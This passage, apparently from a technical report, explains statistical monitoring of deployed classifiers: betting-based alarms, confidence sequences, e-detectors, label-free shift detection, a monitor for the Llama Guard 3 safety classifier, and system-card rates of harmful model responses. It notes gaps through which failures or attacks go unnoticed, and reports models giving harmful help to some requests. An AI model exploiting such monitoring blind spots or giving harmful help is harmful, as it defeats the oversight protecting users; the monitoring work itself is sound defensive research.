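The middle row is the exact test at the 5 percent level. Moving the limit from three errors to four removes most of the false alarms and still catches a severe failure within about three weeks, but a doubling of the error rate then goes unnoticed for more than seven months. (Other methods can bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when a model supplies most of the labels, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, show.)

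Tools that compare inputs instead of labelled errors have the same problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data that had not changed. The population stability index, a popular measure, raised an alarm at its usual limit on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 12 days when each had 150, and on none when each had 300 or more. The other four detectors raised far fewer false alarms on small batches, but one of them almost never detected the changes that Singh introduced.

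Engineers often ignore alerts when false alarms are frequent. In interviews for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers said alert fatigue led people to silence alerts, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. One could remember only one critical alert in years. An earlier version of the study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), reports that one engineer's team dreaded its on-call shifts because of false alarms. That engineer's company was building a model to filter alerts based on which ones people had acted on. The model could reduce false alarms, but if people had wrongly ignored alerts about a category, it could also learn to suppress them.

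Teams can also raise the limits, but then real failures go unnoticed for longer, as the table shows. A good limit is also hard to find. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on the simulated patient group being monitored than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one group didn't carry over to others.

Raising error limits is likely to hurt rare categories most. If the operator compares raw weekly rates with a 5 percent limit, a category with ten labels a week and a true error rate of 2 percent sets off an alarm in 18 percent of weeks, because a single error puts its weekly rate at 10 percent. A category with 400 labels a week and the same true error rate almost never sets one off. The operator will be tempted to relax the limit for the rare category, where there is the least other evidence that the classifier works.

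*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that staff who relied on alerts to check health data missed important events, especially in smaller regions. When no alerts came, they also couldn't tell whether nothing had happened or somebody had set the alert thresholds wrongly.

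## Alarms with a proven false-alarm rate

Weekly tests raise so many false alarms because each one has a new 5 percent chance of raising one. The operator can instead keep a running tally of evidence for each category from week to week, and limit the chance that the tally ever raises a false alarm. From here on, the failure probability $\delta$ is that limit. The proof holds however the inputs change, but it requires correct labels for a fair sample of them.

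### Betting against the error limit

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the filter's error rate in a category is above the limit $\alpha$. Each labelled message from the category settles one bet:

1. Before seeing the label, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$.
2. If the filter handled the message correctly, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $1-\lambda\alpha$. If it made an error, the wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda(1-\alpha)$.
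3. If the wealth has reached $1/\delta$, the operator raises the alarm. Otherwise the gambler bets again.

With $L_i$ equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the wealth after $t$ labels is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(L_i-\alpha)\big).$$

If the category's true error rate is $r_k$, a bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1+\lambda(r_k-\alpha)$ on average. That is at most 1 whenever $r_k \le \alpha$, so the expected wealth never exceeds its starting value of 1, however the stakes vary. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of $1/\delta$. If the chance of doing so were greater than $\delta$, the expected wealth would be greater than $\delta \times 1/\delta = 1$, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, even if the monitoring never ends, a result known as Ville's inequality.

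For the message filter, take a limit of 2 percent and $\delta$ of 5 percent, so the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20. A gambler who suspects that the error rate has risen to 10 percent should stake about 4.08. Each error then multiplies the wealth by 5, which is 0.10/0.02, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.918, which is 0.90/0.98. Here is one possible stream of labels:

| Label | Filter | Wealth afterwards |
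|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | 0.65 |
| 6 | error | 3.3 |
| 7 to 18 | correct | 1.2 |
| 19 | error | 5.9 |
| 20 to 26 | correct | 3.2 |
| 27 | error | 16.2 |
| 28 to 32 | correct | 10.6 |
| 33 | error | 52.9 |

The alarm goes off at label 33, after four errors. The operator can check the tally after every label or once a month without affecting the guarantee.

The labeled examples must be a random sample of the category. In the earlier misuse example, the operator reviewed every flagged request but only one in 50 of the others. One remedy is to bet on only a random one in 50 of the flagged requests as well. This discards most of the labels, leaving about 20 bets a month if there are 1,000 harmful requests.

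### Confidence sequences

The same gambler can bet against every possible error rate at once, with a separate unit of money for each. The operator rules out a rate when the wealth from betting against it reaches $1/\delta$. For the true rate, this ever happens with probability at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the operator never rules it out. The rates that remain at each moment form a confidence interval, and the series of these intervals is a confidence sequence, which means they all hold at once with that probability.

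After the 33 labels above, bets of this kind rule out every error rate below about 2.7 percent. An ordinary exact bound, computed once from four errors in 33 labels, would rule out every rate below 4.2 percent. The betting bound is weaker because it must remain valid even when checked after every label.

The ordinary bound loses its guarantee if the operator checks it repeatedly as data arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations in which nothing changed. A standard bound kept to its 10 percent false-alarm rate when checked once, but soon exceeded it when checked repeatedly on the growing sample. A betting bound stayed within 10 percent under repeated checks. Dividing $\delta$ among the checks also restores the guarantee, but it makes the bounds looser than necessary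 because successive checks share most of their data.

### Testing for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to distinguish changes that hurt a classifier from changes that don't:

1. Before launch, compute an upper bound on the error rate from held-out labels, with failure probability $\delta/2$.
2. After launch, keep a confidence sequence for the new error rate, also with failure probability $\delta/2$.
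3. Raise the alarm when the lower end of the sequence exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

An organisation that has promised a fixed limit can skip the first step and compare the sequence with $\alpha$.

One experiment used altered images of handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently set off the alarm, but moving them within the frame did, although a person would probably consider that the most harmless change. Another experiment used prediction sets for small photographs and a tolerance of 5 points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm. A detector that compares inputs could have raised an alarm at any of these changes.

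When the error rate drifts, this test tracks its average since launch, so a long good record can hide a new failure. Suppose the filter errs on 1 percent of the first 1,000 labelled messages in a category and on 10 percent after that. The average takes another 125 labels to reach 2 percent, and the test needs still more to show with confidence that the average is above 2 percent.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test instead whether the error rate is within the limit at every step. Their gambler sets the stake from the errors so far and bets nothing while the observed rate is at or below the limit, to avoid losing money while the classifier is doing well. They assume nothing about the kind of shift, and the labels need not be independent. But the limit applies to the error rate given everything seen so far, and clustered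 errors can push that rate over the limit even when the average is within it. On Gurram's receipts, where errors clustered, it would be safer to place one bet per receipt, on its average error rate, than one per field.

The experiment used satellite images of land use, with a classifier trained on the first 11 years of data and monitored over the last five. The limit and $\delta$ were both 10 percent. An alarm based on the plain average of observed errors went off too early for some settings of the classifier. Of the methods with a proven false-alarm rate, the betting test detected real violations fastest.

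Timans and colleagues also run a separate bet for each candidate threshold. When every threshold has set off an alarm, the classifier itself probably needs replacing. But the guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it does not protect an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold still looks good.

### How many labels an alarm takes

The number of labels needed depends on how fast the gambler's wealth grows. If the error rate has risen to $q$ and the gambler has chosen the best fixed stake for $q$, each label adds on average

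$$D(q\,\|\,\alpha) = q\ln\frac{q}{\alpha} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}$$

to the logarithm of the wealth. This quantity is the relative entropy between the new error rate and the permitted one. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the alarm takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{D(q\,\|\,\alpha)}$$

labels. For a rise from 2 to 10 percent, $D$ is 0.084 and $\ln 20$ is 3.0, which gives 36 labels. To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten categories at 5 percent, the operator gives each one a $\delta$ of 0.5 percent, and the number rises to 63.

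| Error rate rises from 2% to | Labels to alarm, one category | Labels to alarm in each of ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,350 | 2,390 |
| 4% | 378 | 668 |
| 5% | 184 | 325 |
| 10% | 36 | 63 |
| 20% | 10 | 18 |

These figures are slightly too low. The error that triggers the alarm usually raises the wealth well past the alarm level, as in the stream above, and the excess does not make the alarm come sooner. The true averages for a rise to 10 percent are closer to 43 and 70.

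Even so, the betting test compares well with the weekly tests in the previous section. With 30 labels per category per week and an alarm at four errors, the operator could expect 1.5 false alarms a year. Those tests needed on average 84 labels to detect a rise to 10 percent and about 1,000 to detect a rise to 4 percent. Ten betting tests need about 70 labels for the first and 700 for the second, and the chance that they *ever* raise a false alarm is at most 5 percent. They do better because they carry evidence over from one week to the next.

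That comparison favors the betting tests because it assumes that the gambler knows the new error rate. A gambler whose stake suits 10 percent loses money on average whenever the true rate is below about 5 percent, so may never detect a rise to 4 percent. A simple remedy is to divide the starting unit among three gamblers, with stakes suited to 4, 10 and 30 percent, and add up their wealth. The guarantee still holds. For a rise to 10 percent, the gambler with the right stake now has to turn a third of a unit into 20, which takes about 49 labels instead of 36.

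### Failures that start late

The comparison also assumes that the failure and the betting start at the same time. A gambler with a fixed stake loses money for as long as the filter works. After 200 labels at an error rate of 2 percent, the wealth in the example has typically fallen from one unit to about 1/28,000 of a unit. If the error rate then jumps to 10 percent, it takes about 120 more labels just to get back to one unit.

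Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every observation. Let $F_t$ be the factor by which label $t$ multiplies the wealth. Two versions of the tally, both starting at $M_0=0$, are

$$M_t = (M_{t-1}+1)\,F_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_t = \max(M_{t-1},\,1)\,F_t .$$

The first, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds up the wealth from all the bets. The second, CUSUM, uses only the wealth from the most successful bet. In both, if a failure starts at label 200, a new bet starts there too.

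The guarantee changes because the gambler now puts in a new unit at every label. Even if nothing is wrong, the expected tally after $t$ labels can be as high as $t$. Shin and colleagues call a tally an e-detector if its expected value stays within this limit, including at a stopping time chosen from the data. If the alarm goes off when the tally reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 labels, or about two years for a category with ten labels a week. A rise from 2 to 10 percent then takes about 82 labels to detect, whenever it starts. False alarms are still infrequent, but they are no longer unlikely over the whole life of the system.

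Their example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They kept a tally of the team's winning and losing margins and set an alarm on it so that the first false alarm would come after at least 1,000 games on average. The alarm signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

### Letting a model supply most of the labels

The prediction-powered monitor of Zhang and colleagues combines a few true labels with many from an AI model. At each step it takes $n$ inputs with true labels and $N$ with only the model's labels, and estimates the error rate as

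$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde L_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L_i-\eta\,\tilde L_i\big),$$

where $\tilde L$ is 1 if the classifier disagrees with the model's label. The first term is the error rate according to the model, and the second corrects the model's bias on inputs where the truth is known. With $\eta$ equal to 1, suppose the model finds errors in 4 percent of the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled ones it finds 5 percent, while the true figure is 3 percent. The estimate is then 4 − 2, or 2 percent.

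The correction makes the estimate right on average no matter how bad the model is, so a bad model cannot raise the false-alarm rate above $\delta$. A bad model only makes the estimate noisier, in which case the monitor reduces $\eta$, the weight on the model's labels. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in the same kind of confidence sequence as Podkopaev and Ramdas, so they also monitor the average error rate since the start.

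They tested it with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, and a fairly loose $\delta$ of 25 percent:

| Task | Average error rate passes the limit | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
| A language model answering harder questions | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |

The model's labels shortened the delay by 20 percent in one task and 12 percent in the other. Better models shortened it more. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These savings are worthwhile, but the model's labels do not make a handful of human labels as useful as hundreds.

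The method is easiest to apply to categories the operator can recognise without a label, such as the role of a field. For fraud, the model would also have to predict which unlabelled messages are fraud.

### Reporting which categories changed

An operator with ten tallies wants to know which categories have got worse, and may accept a few wrong names on a long list. The usual measure is the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of the reported categories in which nothing has changed. (If the report is empty, the fraction counts as zero.)

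*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) shows that this measure conflicts with the usual guarantee for change detectors. A procedure with a finite average time to false alarm will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever changes. An operator who waits for that alarm and then reads the report will find only false detections, so the false discovery rate is 100 percent. Increasing the average wait from 1,000 steps to 10,000 delays the report but leaves the rate at 100 percent.

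This result does not apply to the ten plain betting tests with $\delta$ split between them, because they will probably never raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. However, they are slow to detect failures that start late. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a compromise that starts new bets with less and less money, so that the starting amounts never total more than one unit. The bet that starts at label $j$ gets $1/(j(j+1))$ of a unit. In the example, this adds about 126 labels to the delay for a failure at label 200, which is no better than waiting for the original gambler to recover. The compromise is better for a failure at label 1,000, where it adds about 164 labels while the original gambler would need about 600 to recover.

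Their main proposal is to let the permitted error grow with time. They define the error over patience as

$$\sup_{\text{changes}}\ \sup_{\tau}\ \frac{\text{false discovery rate at } \tau}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]},$$

where $\tau$ is any rule for deciding when to stop and read the report, and the outer supremum covers every possible pattern of changes. If this ratio is at most $\beta$, an operator who stops within $B$ steps on average has a false discovery rate of at most $\beta B$. To keep the rate within 5 percent for a year of weekly steps, one sets $\beta$ to 0.05/52.

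The procedure, called e-d-BH, works as follows for $K$ categories:

1. Keep an e-detector for each category.
2. At each step, sort the tallies from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th tally is at least $K/(\beta r)$, and report the top $r$ categories.

For the message filter, each category's weekly factor can be the product of the factors for that week's labels, or 1 if there were none, so the same scheme handles rare and common categories. With ten categories and a horizon of a year, a category that fails alone must reach a tally of 10,400 to raise an alarm. If three fail together, each needs about 3,470. If the error rate rises from 2 to 10 percent, reaching these tallies takes roughly 110 labels for one category, or 97 in each of three. Both counts are well above the 63 in the table, but this scheme also covers failures that start late in the year.

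Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams of measurements over 400 steps, with an error budget of 5 percent. At step 101, the average in some streams rose by half a standard deviation. They compared e-d-BH with a stricter variant, which limits the expected *number* of false reports, and with separate charts that did not correct for the number of streams.

| Method | Chance of a false alarm when nothing changes | Steps to find 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to find 80% of 50 changed streams |
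|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Stricter variant | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |

An older method controlled the false discovery rate at each fixed time but not at times chosen from the data. When nothing had changed and the user stopped at the first alarm, its false discovery rate was 91 percent. Operators usually read the report when an alarm goes off, so the data determine when they read it.

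The guarantee covers only the categories on the current report, which can shrink as well as grow, not every category that has ever been reported. Limiting the fraction of categories reported wrongly makes sense only if one wrong category among several right ones does little harm. If reporting a category takes it out of service, the stricter variant seems the better choice.

### Monitoring without labels

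All of these methods need some true labels, which may arrive late or not at all. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the classifier's error on each input. Because its estimates are poor, they use them only to flag inputs on which a large error is likely. They choose the cut-off on labelled data from before launch, aiming for at most 20 percent of the flags to be wrong. After launch, a confidence sequence tracks the fraction of inputs flagged, and the alarm goes off when that fraction has clearly risen.

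The second model sometimes flags inputs that the classifier handles well. The proof of the false-alarm rate assumes that the average share of such inputs does not rise after launch. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their data, but an operator without labels cannot check it. Most of their experiments also used a more sensitive version of the test, which can raise an alarm if the second model gets better at spotting large errors, even when the number of such errors is unchanged.

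On thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, the method detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67 percent, with 41 percent of alarms false. Income classifiers trained on 2014 census data from single US states were also tested on other states and years. There the method detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, and 2 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 1 percent of the harmful shifts.

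This method's alarms were usually right, but it missed about half of the harmful shifts between states and years, so the absence of an alarm was only weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred. The proof by Han and colleagues implies that no label-free method can avoid such misses when the shift is unrestricted.

Sandoval and Topcu built a similar monitor for classifiers that screen the output of language models. It uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is correct, with one small model for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A CUSUM tally counts how often the estimates are low. Separating the verdicts shows whether the classifier is starting to miss harmful content or block harmless content.

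They tested it on Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, by mixing into the traffic one of ten kinds of harm that the small models had not seen in training. The share of new material rose from zero to 30 percent over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5 percent, about 7,300 items after the rise began. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic.

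That false-alarm rate was measured by experiment rather than proved. Sandoval and Topcu set the alarm levels by replaying 2,000 items of normal traffic thousands of times, with a nominal false-alarm allowance of 30 percent. Those levels are useful only if future normal traffic resembles the replayed items. The method also needs access to the classifier's internals, which a company that rents its classifier through an API may not have. A simpler monitor needs only the classifier's scores, which it compares with scores from normal traffic. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a typical share of 13.4 percent, and raised no false alarms in the same 90 runs. For the alarm alone, the simpler monitor seems the better choice.

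In a longer test, Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences, each introducing several kinds of harm one after another. They repaired the monitor after each alarm and treated the new traffic as normal from then on. In two of the sequences, the last kind of harm set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so they had no labels to show whether the classifier was handling the new material or missing it.

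## What monitoring can replace and what it cannot

An organisation that cannot certify an error bound for a category can still monitor that category. Whether monitoring is an adequate substitute depends on what the organisation wants to claim.

| Claim | Certificate for each category | Informal monitoring | Monitoring with proven alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every category is within its limit at launch | Supported, with failure probability δ | Not supported | Not supported |
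| Somebody will notice a category that starts to fail | Not supported | Likely if the failure is severe and the category gets enough labels | Likely, after a delay that one can estimate but not guarantee |
| No change in the inputs has made the certificate false | Not supported, because the proof assumes it | Not supported, though errors can cast doubt on it | Not supported, though an alarm is strong evidence against it |
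| The total number of errors stays below a limit | Supported on average, while the inputs stay the same | Not supported | Not supported, unless the operator also limits how many inputs the classifier handles |

Monitoring cannot support the first claim because it starts with no data. Suppose a category has an error rate of 4 percent at launch, twice its limit. A proven alarm needs about 378 labels to detect this, which would take about a year at one label a day.

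For the second claim, the proof behind an alarm limits only false alarms. Neither Podkopaev and Ramdas nor Zhang and colleagues prove any limit on missed failures or on the delay in detecting a failure. No limit on the delay can hold for every failure, because a failure can be arbitrarily small. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2 to 2.1 percent would take about 120,000 labels, or more than 300 years at one label a day.

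A very small failure hardly matters, but a short one might. Suppose an attacker gets 50 fraudulent messages past the filter in one afternoon and then stops. Reviewers who sample one message in 100 have a 61 percent chance of seeing none of them.

### Harm before an alarm

Suppose the ten-category filter receives 10,000 messages a day, so its rarest category gets 100, and reviewers label one of those each day, chosen at random. The filter's error rate in that category then rises from 2 to 10 percent. An alarm takes about 36 labels, so the failure lasts about 36 days. At ten errors a day, the filter makes about 360 errors in that time. At the 2 percent limit, it would have made about 72.

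With 20 labels a day from the category, the alarm goes off after about two days, by which time the filter has made about 20 errors. Getting 20 labels a day is easy if the operator can tell which category a message belongs to when it arrives. If the category is defined by the true label, such as fraud, reviewers would have to label about 2,000 random messages a day to find 20, unless they can sample more heavily where fraud is likely.

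| Error rate rises from 2% to | Labels to alarm | Errors before the alarm, one label a day | Errors before the alarm, 20 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,350 | 4,050 | 200 |
| 4% | 378 | 1,510 | 76 |
| 5% | 184 | 920 | 46 |
| 10% | 36 | 360 | 18 |
| 20% | 10 | 200 | 10 |

Smaller failures do more total harm before the alarm because they go undetected for much longer. An operator who plans only for a sudden collapse will underestimate the number of errors.

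The figures in the table are also close to the best case. The restarting tally needs about 82 labels to detect a rise to 10 percent that may start at any time. By then, the filter has made 820 errors at one label a day, or 41 at 20 labels a day.

Errors also continue while the operator waits for labels and decides what to do. If the category gets $N_k$ inputs and $m_k$ labels a day, the alarm takes $T$ labels, each label arrives $d$ days late and the response takes $s$ days, then at an error rate of $q$ the classifier makes about

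$$N_k\, q\left(\frac{T}{m_k} + d + s\right)$$

errors before somebody stops it. With 20 labels a day, a three-day wait for labels and a two-day response, the total for a rise to 10 percent is 68 instead of 18. Buying more labels would then do little good, since 50 of the 68 errors come from the two delays.

Whether that many errors is acceptable depends on what each one costs. If each error leads to a $5 refund and each label costs $1, going from one label a day to 20 saves about $1,700 per failure and costs about $6,900 a year, so it pays only if the category fails more than four times a year. If each error is a $500 fraud loss, the same labels save $171,000 per failure.

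Some errors are unacceptable even once, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or sending a large payment that nobody can recover. An alarm cannot prevent the first one, because it goes off only after a reviewer has found an error. A certificate for the category wouldn't be enough either, because a 2 percent limit allows two errors a day in the rarest category, or 730 a year, about twice the 360 in the example. For these errors, the operator needs a check before the action takes effect, such as a person's approval.

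### Limiting exposure

A per-category certificate bounds the expected number of errors only while the inputs stay the same, and an alarm doesn't bound it. A confidence sequence that allows for drift, such as the one Podkopaev and Ramdas use, can bound the average error rate so far, and therefore the harm already done, but not future errors.

To limit those whatever the inputs do, the operator can limit how many inputs the classifier handles. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, do this for software updates that a company releases to a growing fraction of its users. The company first sets a budget for total harm and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. At each stage, the method:

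1. Estimates the harm so far by comparing users who have the update with users who don't.
2. Predicts the harm that a larger release would do.
3. Chooses the largest release whose chance of exhausting the budget is within that stage's share of $\delta$.
4. Withdraws the update if the budget appears to be spent.

The guarantee depends on a statistical model of the outcomes, so it is weaker than the distribution-free guarantees in earlier sections. It also covers only the release period, which ends when half the users have the update.

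A cruder version needs no model, because a classifier cannot make more errors than it has inputs. If the filter acts on only ten of the category's 100 messages a day, it makes at most ten errors a day, even if it fails completely. If reviewers label all ten, a rise in the error rate to 10 percent sets off the alarm after about four errors. This works only for a category that the operator can recognise on arrival, and people have to handle the other 90 messages.

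### Testing the certificate's assumption

Monitoring can test whether deployment resembles calibration, which no launch certificate can do. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. Their report for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They describe broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but say that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. They list how often to monitor among the open questions.

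Suppose a category's error rate is certified to be at most 2 percent, with a 5 percent chance that the certificate is false, and an alarm with the same limit has a false-alarm probability of 5 percent. If the inputs have not changed and the labels are correct, the alarm can go off only if the certificate was false from the start or the alarm is false, and the chance of either is at most 10 percent. An alarm is therefore good evidence that the inputs have changed in a way that matters.

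The operator has to run this test for each category. Suppose the filter's overall error rate is 1.5 percent, and it then starts getting every message in the rarest category wrong. The overall rate rises to about 2.5 percent. An alarm on the overall rate goes off after about 5,100 labels, or 51 days at 100 random labels a day. By then the filter has made about 5,100 errors in that category. If the overall rate started at 0.9 percent, it would rise to only 1.9 percent, and the alarm would probably never go off. With the stake used in the previous section, an alarm on a separate tally for the category goes off at the tally's second label.

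The certificate may be false even when no alarm goes off, because monitoring can miss a failure. To support the claim that a category is still within its limit, the operator needs enough labels to certify it again.

### Earning a certificate after launch

Random labels from monitoring can eventually provide that certificate, or a first certificate for a category that had too few examples at launch. Basu simulated this for the overall error rate on the MASSIVE voice commands, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both set to 10 percent. Basu drew 20 random subsets of the calibration data at each of nine sizes and computed how many commands the classifier could accept.

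With Hoeffding's bound and thresholds tested from the highest down, the smallest usable sample in Basu's series had 150 examples, and with it the classifier accepted 62 percent of commands on average. When Basu split $\delta$ over 100 thresholds instead, no threshold qualified until the sample reached 400 examples, and the classifier then accepted 58 percent. Each of these sizes is the first in the series above the minimum that Hoeffding's formula gives. The exact bound has a much lower minimum, so it would probably have been usable with fewer examples.

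Basu's plan for new deployments uses these results to decide how much the classifier may take over from the large model at each step, up to more than 92 percent of queries beyond 400 examples. The plan has two gaps:

- Each step relies on a new certificate with its own failure probability. If the operator certifies at 150 examples and again at 400, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 20 percent. Basu leaves certificates that stay valid as data accumulate to future work.
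- While the large model answers every query, each answer can serve as a label once somebody has verified it. After the classifier takes over, only the queries it defers get such answers, and those are the ones it was least sure about. The operator has to keep sending a random sample of the accepted queries to the large model as well.

If one message a day is labeled from the filter's rarest category, certifying an error rate of at most 2 percent takes at least 149 days, and longer if the filter gets any of those messages wrong. By day 149, the filter will have received 14,900 messages from the category.

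If the operator can recognise the category on arrival, they can collect labels much faster by having the filter defer the whole category to people, who answer all 100 messages a day, and recording what the filter would have done. This produces 149 labels in two days without any automated errors. Two days of messages may not be typical of the year, however, so a few weeks would be safer.

The operator also has to decide in advance how to analyse the labels. If the operator recomputes the exact bound after every label and stops as soon as the category passes, a category with a true error rate just above 2 percent will get a certificate within 1,000 labels about one time in six, instead of the promised one in 20. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that, for prediction sets, the threshold is certain to break the limit at some point if the operator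 keeps reapplying a correction designed for a single sample size as the data grow.

One remedy is to fix the sample size. For example, the operator could commit to computing the exact bound once, at 313 labels, and certifying the category if there are at most two errors.

The other is a method that is valid at any stopping time. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) reverses the bet behind the alarms, so that the gambler bets that the error rate is *below* the limit. The system starts by deferring everything. It may lower its threshold once the bets on the new threshold and on every stricter one have each multiplied the gambler's money by $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate is within the limit at every threshold the system ever uses. One of the paper's examples is a safety classifier that screens a language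 model's answers before a user sees them.

At a 2 percent limit, a gambler who stakes the maximum reaches $1/\delta$ after 149 correct labels, the same number as for the exact bound, but loses everything at the first error. With half the maximum stake, it takes 296 correct labels, and each error adds about 68. At one label a day, being able to look at any time therefore adds about five months if the filter makes no errors. Hultberg and colleagues' formula, which works directly on the observed error rate, needs at least 355 labels for these settings. An operator who doesn't need a certificate until some larger sample size can choose that size in advance and get a tighter bound from then on.

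These methods assume that all labels come from one unchanging distribution. Labels collected over many months may not, so the operator should keep the alarm running while using these methods.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm protects people only if it leads to a change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic AI risks, notes that a hazard may remain after it is detected if nobody has the authority to intervene. The operator should therefore decide before launch how to respond to an alarm.

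If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is 5 percent, the operator can let an alarm stop the classifier automatically and check the labels afterwards. With an informal test that produces 11 false alarms a year, automatic stops would be too disruptive, so somebody has to investigate each alarm first while any errors continue.

Somebody also has to do the work the classifier was doing. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of automated scheduling, argues that a fallback supports automation only if it can produce and check an acceptable alternative before the deadline. If the operator can recognise the rarest category on arrival, the fallback has to handle 100 messages a day. If not, the filter cannot defer that category alone, and the operator has to raise the shared threshold or switch the filter off, which could send people up to 10,000 messages a day. A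 team that normally reviews 100 needs extra staff on call or a rule for which messages can wait.

The operator should also keep accepted messages long enough to find and correct the errors made before the alarm. The plan also needs a condition for restarting the classifier, such as a new certificate based on labels collected after the change. Without one, the people handling the extra messages will be tempted to restart it too early.

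### Two model statements

Han and colleagues advise deployers to begin by stating how they expect the inputs to change. Both statements below do so. The first is for an overall certificate with informal monitoring:

> We tested the filter on 1,000 messages chosen at random from June's traffic. As long as new messages resemble those, the filter both acts on and misclassifies at most 2 percent of all messages. Our method gives a false limit for at most one test sample in 20. The limit is an average over all messages and does not apply to any single category, so the error rate in small categories could be much higher. Each day we review 100 messages chosen at random, including messages that the filter handled by itself. Each month we publish an estimated error rate for every category, with its margin of error, but we may still not notice a category that is failing.

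The organisation may not add that the error rate is within 2 percent in every category, that monitoring keeps the error rate below 2 percent, or that a month without visible problems shows the small categories are fine. It also may not repeat the 2 percent figure in December without checking whether the messages have changed since June.

The second statement is for an overall certificate with proven alarms. It keeps the first five sentences and continues:

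We also test each of the ten categories against a 2 percent limit, using randomly chosen messages that people have labelled. If every category stays within that limit, the chance that we ever raise an alarm is at most 5 percent. We cannot guarantee that we will notice every failure. If the error rate in the smallest category rose from 2 to 10 percent, we estimate that the alarm would take at least 70 days and the filter would make at least 700 errors in that category before then. Within a day of an alarm, the filter will stop acting by itself, and it will not resume until we certify it again.

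This organisation may not claim that the absence of an alarm proves every category is within its limit, that the 70 days are a maximum, or that a 5 percent chance of a false alarm means a 95 percent chance of catching a failure. The chance of catching a failure depends on how large it is, how long it lasts and how many labels the category gets.

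## What AI developers and regulators report by category

AI developers publish most of their error rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give some results for each kind of harm and others only as an average. None of the results below is a certificate, because the test prompts are not a random sample of what users send. OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Both companies also ran most of these tests without the extra filters that protect the deployed model. The deployed systems are probably safer for ordinary users than these results suggest, but the results do not establish an upper limit on their error rates.

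### One average over 16 kinds of harm

In its broadest test, Anthropic sent Opus 5 single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave harmful help to 3.66 percent of them. The card gives separate rates for only a few areas. The table shows the results for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds.

| Area | Harmful responses to single requests | Inappropriate handling of longer conversations |
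|---|---|---|
| All 16 areas | 3.66% (± 0.16) | – |
| Child safety | 0% | 14% (± 4) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.72% (± 0.20) | 31% (± 9) |
| Disordered eating | 3.11% (± 0.56) | – |
| Elections | 0% | 9% (± 4) |

The average is higher than every individual rate listed with it. If the areas in the table are among the 16, at least one of the others must be above 3.66 percent, and it could be far above. For example, if all 16 areas had the same number of prompts and one unlisted area accounted for all the remaining errors, that area's error rate would be about 55 percent.

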